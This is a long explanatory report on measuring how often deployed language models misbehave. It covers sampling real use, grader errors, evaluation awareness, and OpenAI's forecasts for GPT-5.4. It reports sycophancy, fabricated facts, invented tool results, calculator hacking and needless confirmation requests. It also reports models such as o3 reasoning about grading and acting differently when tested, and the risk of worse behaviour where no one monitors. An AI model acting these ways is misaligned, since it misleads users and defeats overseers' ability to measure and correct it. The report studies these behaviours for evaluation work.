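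| Log entries | Scores from the experiment | Experiment alone | Best method using the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when the experiment had only 20 scores, but no longer did at 200. The differences are small. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its result with 20 scores moved from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew, so chance could explain gaps of that size. The log alone also did about as well as any combination, which suggests that the artificial confounding did little harm in this test. No method was best in every case, and the paper advises confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

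The developer can compare many behaviour rates without random assignment. For example, a grader needs only an answer and its context to label whether it endorses a false claim, so replaying the same contexts with both models is enough. Random assignment is necessary when the outcome depends on the person, as satisfaction does, or on how a whole conversation develops.

Fixed benchmarks give every model the same items, so differences between tasks don't confound comparisons between models. They also raise few privacy problems, and outsiders can rerun them. Their results can differ widely from those in real use. According to figures published by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks in METR's fixed set that would take a person about 2 hours. In samples of real use, it reached the same success rate on tasks of about 3.5 hours in the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai.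 Users can break a long task into steps and correct the model as it goes, but they also tend to bring tasks that they expect to work. The benchmark avoids that selection, so it is the fairer basis for comparing Sonnet 4.5 with another model.

A developer can get much of the same protection by drawing a few thousand real contexts once and giving them to every model it wants to compare, as in T-Tech's internal benchmark. The developer still has to decide whose contexts to draw, and the choice can determine which model does better. Model B might have rates of 2 per cent in programming and 6 per cent in advice, compared with model A's 1 and 9 per cent. A would then do slightly better on contexts from its own users, with 2.6 per cent against 2.8, but B would do better on contexts from B's users, with 4.8 per cent against 6.6.

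## Why the timing of samples matters

A score describes a service only as it ran when the samples were taken. If a developer samples in September, both the contexts that users provide and the service itself may be different by October. Companies update models, rewrite system prompts and move requests between servers, and they sometimes introduce faults without noticing.

Providers don't announce all of these changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first fragments of an answer. They compared each run of 24 readings with the next 24 and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has roughly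 a 7 per cent chance of changing in any month. Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models and none were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can detect a single step of extra training, so some of the changes may have made no practical difference to users.

The mix of users also changes, even within a day. If people ask for more personal advice and less programming help at midnight than at noon, a model that endorses false claims mostly when giving advice will endorse them at a higher overall rate at midnight, even though the model hasn't changed.

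### Sampling schedules

Suppose a behaviour rate follows a smooth daily cycle, from a low of 2 per cent at 9 a.m. to a high of 6 per cent at 9 p.m. A developer who samples at 9 every morning will get about 2 per cent each time, even though the average over the day is 4 per cent. Adding a second fixed time may not reveal the cycle. Samples at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. catch the two extremes, but samples at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. both give 4 per cent.

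Purely random sampling gives every hour an equal chance of being chosen, but small samples leave gaps. If a tester picks seven random moments in a week, each day has a 34 per cent chance of being missed, and the chance of covering all seven days is below 1 per cent. The classic ESM schedule avoids these gaps by picking one random moment in each block of time. If behaviour follows a smooth daily cycle, picking one random moment in every three-hour block removes about 95 per cent of the variance that the cycle would add to an average over purely random times.

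Sampling at evenly spaced times would also average out a smooth cycle, but the samples could coincide with something else that runs on a schedule, such as a maintenance job that starts on the hour.

The choice of schedule matters most to outside testers, who can run only a few sessions. A developer who draws 2,000 exchanges at random from a month's log gets about 67 a day without dividing the month into blocks of time. Random draws also take more exchanges from busy hours, which is right for estimating a rate per output. Drawing equal numbers from each block gives quiet hours too much weight unless the developer weights the results by traffic. For example, if nights take up half the time but only a fifth of the traffic, and the behaviour appears in 1 per cent of outputs at night and 3 per cent by day, the rate per output is 2.6 per cent. A schedule that counts every hour equally gives an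 unweighted estimate of 2 per cent.

### A possible cycle in the model itself

A model's performance could also vary with the time of day, even when the questions stay the same. Demand on shared servers rises in working hours, and a provider might respond by sending some requests to a compressed version of the model. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such a cycle in a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o. They used one multiple-choice question from the German Physics Olympiad, about how long two batteries can power two bulbs. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they asked the model this question ten times every three hours, with the same wording and settings. Each of the four options counted for a quarter of the score, which ran from 0 to 1.

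The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 and showed no overall drift. The researchers averaged each batch of ten and applied a Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves and measures the strength of each. Six waves passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together they accounted for 20.3 per cent of the variance in the batch averages, and the combined wave varied by 0.139 from its lowest point to its highest. None had a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the daily rhythm differs between weekdays and weekends, which would produce waves of 21 and 28 hours instead. The 21.0-hour wave fits this explanation well and the 30.9-hour wave less well.

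The paper's own figures give little evidence of a real cycle. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or about 0.0068, even if nothing changed over time. The strengths of the six waves and their 20.3 per cent share of the variance imply a total variance of about 0.0069. Chance could explain nearly all of this, and any real changes over time would have a standard deviation of only about 0.01. The significance test also gave each frequency a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so about four of the roughly 88 frequencies would pass even if the data were pure noise.

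The study covers one task and one model, and it doesn't establish a cause. Tschisgale and Wulff propose repeating it on a locally run model, where no other users compete for the server. There is little other evidence. Chauvin and colleagues found no lasting change in the same GPT-4o snapshot between June and December 2025, but their 24-hour averages would hide a daily cycle. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on the same task over five days and found faster responses at the weekend but fairly stable scores.

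Tschisgale and Wulff recommend sampling evenly over one or more full weeks, with several answers each time. This is good advice for sampling real use even if the cycle they report turns out to be noise, because people ask for different things at different times of the week.

### Variation within one deployment

Behaviour rates also change from week to week while the same model is deployed. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as fabricating facts or producing hateful content, during OpenAI's deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Measured as ratios, the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive models. For the categories with the largest movements, above the 75th percentile, the change between models was larger.

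Some of the variation within deployments came from OpenAI's adjustments, including new system prompts, and some must be chance. The GPT-5.1 sample had about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, so a behaviour that occurs 11 times in 100,000 would appear five or six times in an average week, and could easily appear three times one week and nine the next. Someone comparing one week of an old model with one week of a new one could mistake this ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. Sampling several weeks of each model or replaying the same contexts with both reduces this risk.

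### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

Three incidents provide a rough test of the claim that repeated sampling would catch what benchmarks miss. In the first, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update had generally done well on the company's fixed tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update, monitored early use and feedback for two days, and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on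 Monday.

The live trial already sampled real use, but OpenAI judged it by thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage patterns, all of which can reward flattery. Grading the same conversations for sycophancy would probably have exposed the problem before launch. OpenAI hasn't published the rates, but if the update had raised the share of sycophantic answers from 5 to 10 per cent, grading about 430 answers from each version would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. A good sycophancy benchmark might also have exposed the problem. Sampling that began only after launch could have saved two or three days at most.

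### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

Faults affected Anthropic's models for weeks in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A third-party summary of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives the initial share as 0.8 per cent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share rose after 29 August and reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. In late August, a server misconfiguration began corrupting some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and a compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

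Users noticed worse and less consistent answers, but their experiences varied. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and the routing was "sticky", so their later messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic's tests didn't capture the decline, partly because, the company explains, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

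A random sample could have missed the routing error as well. Suppose 10 per cent of normal answers contain a serious mistake and misrouting doubles that rate. The table shows how many answers each side of a comparison needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| Comparison | Rates of serious mistakes | Answers needed from each side |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, before the fault and with 0.8% misrouted | 10% and 10.08% | 2.2 million |
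| All requests, before the fault and with 16% misrouted | 10% and 11.6% | 5,900 |
| Correctly routed and misrouted requests | 10% and 20% | 200 |

For most of August, no realistic sample of all requests would have revealed the error. Comparing servers would have revealed it if Anthropic had recorded which server produced each answer and sampled each group separately. Corrupted text should have been easier to find in a random sample because it is normally so rare that a few cases would stand out. Anthropic's remedies include running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. This repeats the measurements over time, but the evaluations must still be able to detect the kind of fault that occurs.

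### The Claude Code regressions

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to products built around its models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives their dates and effects:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
| Fault that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
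| System-prompt limits on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Poorer coding |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected different users at different times, so symptoms depended on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic began investigating in early March but had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. User reports eventually led it to the causes. Regular random samples from before March would have given it a baseline for judging the complaints.

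Sampling would have helped differently with each change. Anthropic had already found in tests that lower effort made answers slightly worse and much faster. The company misjudged whether its users wanted better answers or faster ones, and a grader that labels only the quality of answers couldn't have corrected that mistake.

The idle-session fault is the strongest example in favour of random sampling. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use all failed to catch it. Hour-long pauses are common in ordinary work but not in a typical benchmark run. A random sample of whole sessions would have included some with pauses, and a grader looking for repetition and forgotten decisions could have found that both were more common after a pause, provided someone had thought to sort the sessions by idle time. Staff use was a poor substitute for such a sample because many employees ran a different build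 from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display hid the fault in most command-line sessions.

Several weeks of testing had shown no decline from the length limits, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during its investigation, one showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that meant a fall from 50 to 47 per cent of tasks solved, detecting it reliably with separate random samples would have taken about 4,300 tasks in each. Running the broader set before release would have been quicker and would have kept the change from reaching users.

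### Dates and versions

A developer who samples all month can still miss a change by pooling the results. If a behaviour appears in 2 per cent of outputs for three weeks and 8 per cent in the fourth, the monthly rate is 3.5 per cent, which does not match the rate in any week. With 500 outputs sampled each week, the weekly counts would be about 10, 10, 10 and 40, and the change would be obvious.

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked several GPT models as they repeatedly predicted the same property of materials over 18 months. GPT-4o's error differed from its average by as much as 43 per cent, which the paper attributes to a hidden change in the endpoint on 20 November 2024. It recommends publishing the exact model version and the date with every result. The Claude Code incident is a reason to add the system prompt, the product build and the default settings, all of which can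 change while the model's name stays the same.

Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes cheaply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a slight change to the model shifts that split. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, sending each endpoint up to five such prompts three times per check, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with a completely different model. Hourly checks would cost an average of about 50 cents per endpoint per year. When a check detects a change, a tester can start a new sample instead of adding to the old one. But these checks wouldn't have detected the Claude Code regressions, because the API was working normally throughout.

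## How outputs are scored, and whether testing changes them

After a developer draws a sample, a grader, usually another model, labels which outputs show the behaviour. The grader's mistakes affect the measured rate, and when the behaviour is rare, they can outnumber the real cases.

### From a definition to a label

Grading starts with a written definition of the behaviour. For "endorses a user's false claim", the definition has to specify how to grade a reply that ignores a false claim the user mentioned in passing, or one that agrees in one sentence and corrects the user in the next. Some behaviours take little judgement to grade, such as telling the user that the model is working in the background when it isn't, which is one of the 20 that Williams and colleagues counted in ChatGPT traffic. Another of the 20 is presenting uncertain information as certain, and two careful readers could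 easily disagree about whether a reply does that.

The definition also determines what the grader needs to see. Williams and colleagues define fabricated facts as information the model presents as true even though its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) indicates otherwise. A grader that sees only the answer can't apply this definition. OpenAI doesn't publish the raw chain of thought, so outsiders would have to count something slightly different.

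Two tools can also count different things under similar names. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of how users abuse chatbots, examined 223 messages that a moderation tool had flagged as harassment but a list of abusive words had not. Only 8.1 per cent were aimed at the assistant, and the rest were requests for toxic content.

The developer then writes the definition into the grader's instructions. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort to label only the last answer in each conversation. To check a grader, people label some of the same outputs, preferably without seeing its verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the grader's verdict, which biases people's answers towards it.

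Comparing the grader's labels with people's gives its sensitivity, which is the share of bad outputs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of clean outputs it leaves unflagged. Overall agreement is a poor substitute for either. If 10 in 100,000 outputs are bad, a grader that never flags anything will agree with people 99.99 per cent of the time.

### Rare behaviours and false flags

Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000, and the grader catches 90 per cent of bad outputs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones. It will flag nine of the ten bad outputs and about 100 of the 99,990 clean ones. The developer will report a rate of about 109 per 100,000, and only about 8 per cent of the flags will be right. The same grader works well for common behaviours:

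| True rate per 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Reported rate per 100,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 95 | 4,595 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 999 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 109 | 8% |

The number of false flags hardly changes down the table because almost all outputs are clean in every row. With common behaviours, the cases that the grader misses matter more. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true rate at which the two errors balance:

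(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For this grader it is about 1 per cent. The grader overstates rates below that and understates rates above it.

False flags also make changes harder to detect. If a new model doubles the true rate from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the reported rate rises only from 109 to 118.

Crude tools can be worse than this example. In the study of chatbot abuse, the word list for hate flagged 0.010 per cent of messages, and only 1.3 per cent of the flags the team checked were right. Model graders can do much better. OpenAI's grader for unsafe help with self-harm flagged 3.7 in 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers in real use. Even if every flag was wrong, its specificity on that traffic would have been about 99.996 per cent. But we can't tell from this figure how many of the flagged answers were unsafe.

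A grader can also miss most of the defects it is meant to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader monitoring AI agents that handle customers' transactions, and found that it caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a grader this weak flags one turn in ten, the true rate could be from 29 to 56 per cent. This range is rough because the paper measured the catch rate by pattern, not by turn. On one set of conversations the grader flagged nothing, which leaves no basis for correcting the measured rate.

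### Correcting the count

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 109 per 100,000, a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent, this gives the correct answer of 10 per 100,000. If the developer instead assumes a specificity of 99.89 per cent, the answer is about −1 per 100,000, which is impossible. Assuming 99.91 per cent gives about 21 per 100,000. An error of one flag per 10,000 clean outputs in the assumed specificity can therefore double the estimate or make it negative.

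Lee and colleagues show how uncertain the corrected rate is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − R)² Sp(1 − Sp)/h₀ + R² Se(1 − Se)/h₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, R the corrected rate, n the number of outputs graded, and Se and Sp the grader's sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled h₀ clean outputs and h₁ bad ones to measure the grader's errors. Grading more outputs reduces only the first term. For a rare behaviour R² is tiny, so the last term adds little and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from specificity.

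Suppose people have labelled 10,000 clean outputs. The standard error of the corrected rate is then about 35 per 100,000, three and a half times the true rate, whether a million or a billion outputs are graded. Repeated sampling can't fix this, because the same error affects every batch. Reducing the standard error to 5 per 100,000 would take about 500,000 human-labelled clean outputs.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for a set of film recommendations were impossible because they fell below zero. This happened because the team had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same formula to correct a count of similar review comments, and replaces negative results with zero. A reader could mistake such a zero for evidence that something never happens, so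 it needs an interval beside it.

For rare behaviours, having people read every flagged output usually takes less work. In a sample of a million, the grader in the example would flag about 1,090 outputs, and people would find about 90 real cases among them. Their review removes the false flags, so only the missed cases have to be estimated.

Missed cases are harder to count. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), people rechecked 4,800 conversations that a model had labelled non-toxic and found four toxic ones. That is 83 per 100,000, with a 95 per cent interval of 23 to 213, which is far too wide to measure a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real mental-health chats, clinicians reviewed a random 600 conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. Even if a review of that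 size finds no missed cases, it can only show that the rate is below about 500 per 100,000.

The developer can also test the grader on outputs already known to be bad. An earlier grader or a user usually noticed these outputs, so they may not include the kinds that everyone misses. Confirmed flags therefore give a reliable minimum for the rate of bad outputs, but the maximum often stays uncertain.

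Comparisons between models need extra care because a grader's error rates can differ from one model's answers to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two graders mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Fiedler measured grader quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both models, one comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. A developer that replays the same contexts with an old and a new model therefore needs human labels for both models' answers.

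### How consistent graders are

A grader may also label the same output differently a second time. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured this on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judges which of two answers is better. In three identical runs, GPT-4.1 judged the same two models' answers to the same 500 questions at temperature zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. On average, any two runs gave different results (win, tie or loss) for 21.2 per cent of the questions.

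The overall score stayed stable because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 questions whose results changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Most were near ties. Results changed for 43 per cent of the questions that a separate run had scored as exact ties, compared with about 5 per cent of the clearest cases.

Random mistakes don't cancel out this way when the behaviour is rare. If there are 10,000 clean outputs for every bad one, nearly all random mistakes are false flags, which push the rate up. Grading the flagged outputs again removes most of these false flags. If the 100 false flags in the earlier example were due to chance, regrading all 109 flagged outputs would leave only about eight, almost all of them real. But if the grader misreads the same outputs every time, nearly all the false flags will remain and people will have to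 check them.

Grading each output several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random error. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the majority, and it took 11 votes to match the 50-vote verdict with 95 per cent probability. The majority is only the grader's usual verdict, which may still be wrong.

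Changing the instructions can make a grader more consistent without making it more accurate. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions, only 5.6 per cent of results changed between identical runs. But 41.6 per cent differed from those under the original instructions, mainly because GPT-4.1 returned many more ties.

Graders also vary in how strict they are. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models grade their own and one another's answers to the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, on a scale from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 5.99. If one grader chosen at random grades one answer to each question, differences in strictness account for more than 94 per cent of the variance in a model's average score. Adding questions doesn't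 reduce this part of the variance.

Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges so that each grades an equal share of the answers, which takes no more gradings than using a single judge. With five gradings per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51 per cent of trials, while rotated judges disagreed with it in 20 per cent. Rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a tendency to score long answers higher.

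A developer that changes its grader halfway through a year may see a jump in the measured behaviour rate that is not caused by the model. Regrading some earlier outputs with the new grader would show how much of the jump comes from the change of grader.

### Whether models recognise tests

Even a perfect grader can only label what the model did under the conditions of the measurement. ESM participants know they are in a study, and some in the Chicago research felt more constrained as their week went on. A similar concern for models is evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested.

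The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to show it a transcript and ask which one it came from. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where guessing would score 0.5 in both cases.

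Li and colleagues updated the method with 746 transcripts and 12 models, choosing up to five questions that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

Williams and colleagues compared ordinary tests of GPT-5.2 with its real use. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript. Monitors searched the chain of thought for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task's scenario.

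| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Stated awareness of an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

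Replayed conversations looked almost the same as real ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of them as tests. On the other two measures, the rates were also within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

In that comparison, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. A new model tested before release has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier answers, and it might notice the mismatch. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, with Claude's transcripts seeming the most natural. Having another model rewrite up to the last nine messages didn't remove the effect. A result for one model replaying its own conversations may therefore not carry over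 to another model, though these findings don't show that models can recognise a replay.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the developer has to simulate the files and websites that the agent would use. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate these, then showed another copy of the model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated run only 11.6 per cent of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original run, the matching code, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

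Asking a model directly whether it is being tested may prompt it to notice more than it would by itself, so Li and colleagues treat the answers as an upper limit on awareness, provided the model answers honestly. Counting spontaneous statements can underestimate awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open-weight models. A simple classifier separated tests from real prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no verbal sign of awareness, and the two measures hardly correlated.

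### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise tests makes a benchmark inaccurate only if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 2 per cent of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 5 per cent otherwise. If it recognises 99 per cent of test items and mistakes 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests, its misbehaviour rate will be about 2.0 per cent on the benchmark and about 4.8 per cent in real use. If it misbehaves 5 per cent of the time either way, both rates will be 5 per cent, however well it recognises tests.

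The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is much less consistent than the evidence that models recognise tests. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* located internal activity related to test awareness in several open reasoning models. Strengthening or weakening this activity significantly changed how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two experiments that added or removed thoughts about evaluation. In one, this changed how often models took covert actions. In the other, it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

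The disagreement may arise because models draw different conclusions when they recognise a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied how often Qwen3-32B complied with requests from FORTRESS, a safety test. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting such thoughts into its reasoning shifted its behaviour in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. An average over both kinds of thought could show almost no effect even though each kind has a large one.

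Schoen and Nitishinskaya, at OpenAI, found similarly mixed results in o3, an earlier reasoning model. In one test, o3 learned that a high score would prevent its deployment. Between a late stage of training and release, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of runs, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In another test, which gave the model a reason to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had just stopped writing down its calculations.

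The effect of testing on behaviour varies in size and even direction with the model and the test, so no standard adjustment can turn a benchmark result into a rate for real use. Evaluators may sometimes be unable to use the results at all. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was in a test.

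### When a model knows that its traffic may be read

Sampling real use after the fact avoids the most direct way that testing can change a model's outputs. The model has already answered when the developer samples the conversation, so sampling can't change the answer, whereas a student in a pager study hears the pager before filling in the form. Even the 5.4 per cent of real conversations that look like tests belong in the sample, because if the model behaves unusually in them, real users receive the unusual answers.

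A model can still know in general that its developer reads some of its traffic. If it behaves well everywhere for that reason, the sampled rate is correct as long as the monitoring and the model's belief in it continue. The rate would not predict the model's behaviour if either stopped.

The error is larger if the model expects monitoring in some places and not in others. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works where data retention is sensitive and concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions. Such conversations often lie outside the sampling frame. A capable model may be able to infer from its system prompt that it is in one of them, in which case its behaviour would be worst in conversations that nobody samples.

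There is little sign of this so far. The researchers confirmed metagaming by hand in about 0.03 per cent of answers in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in internal coding work with OpenAI's Codex. None of these cases showed awareness of where the model was running. But the counts include only reasoning that the model wrote down.

Training against the faults that testing finds can also make the measurement less accurate. If the developer trained the next model against every fault its grader caught, a growing share of the remaining faults would be ones the grader misses, and the reported fault rate would fall faster than the true rate. A second grader that is not used in training, along with regular human checks, would make this easier to notice.

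Replay allows a direct test of whether a model behaves differently when it expects to be monitored. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which some agents are told that university researchers are monitoring them, others that nobody is, and others that researchers are the audience but aren't monitoring. A developer could add similar statements to the same few thousand real contexts and compare the behaviour rates. A clear difference would show that the model's behaviour depends partly on whether it expects someone to be watching. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because a model told that nobody is watching might take the statement itself as a sign of a test.

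## Whether sampled use forecasts behaviour after release

A developer samples this month's conversations hoping to learn about conversations it hasn't seen, including those its next model will have. The direct way to test whether this works is to write down a forecast, release the model and count what happens. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best such test so far. They replayed recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and used the rate of each misbehaviour in the replays as a forecast of its rate in real use. They call this method deployment simulation.

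### From old conversations to a forecast

The team draws user messages uniformly at random from the current model's recent conversations and has the new model answer each one. If someone sent six messages planning a holiday and the team draws the fourth, the new model receives the first three messages with the current model's answers, then answers the fourth.

An automated audit searches the new answers for untracked kinds of misbehaviour. The team adds any that the audit finds to its list, writes grading instructions for every behaviour and then freezes them. The forecast is the share of replayed answers that the grader flags. After release, the same grader labels a random sample of the new model's real answers.

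The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several of these nine are refined versions of categories from *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, which OpenAI researchers published in December 2025.

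The data come from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The first set of contexts came from GPT-5 conversations, so the team made forecasts for the three later releases. It made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively, but registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests before anyone looked at the outcomes.

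The forecasts had two rivals. One was OpenAI's existing test of hard prompts, which are real conversations chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on such prompts are far higher than in ordinary use, so the team had to convert them. For each behaviour it fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

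This line can easily be wrong because it has two unknowns and is based on only three models. The other competing forecast was that GPT-5.4 would show each behaviour as often as GPT-5.2 had.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
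| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

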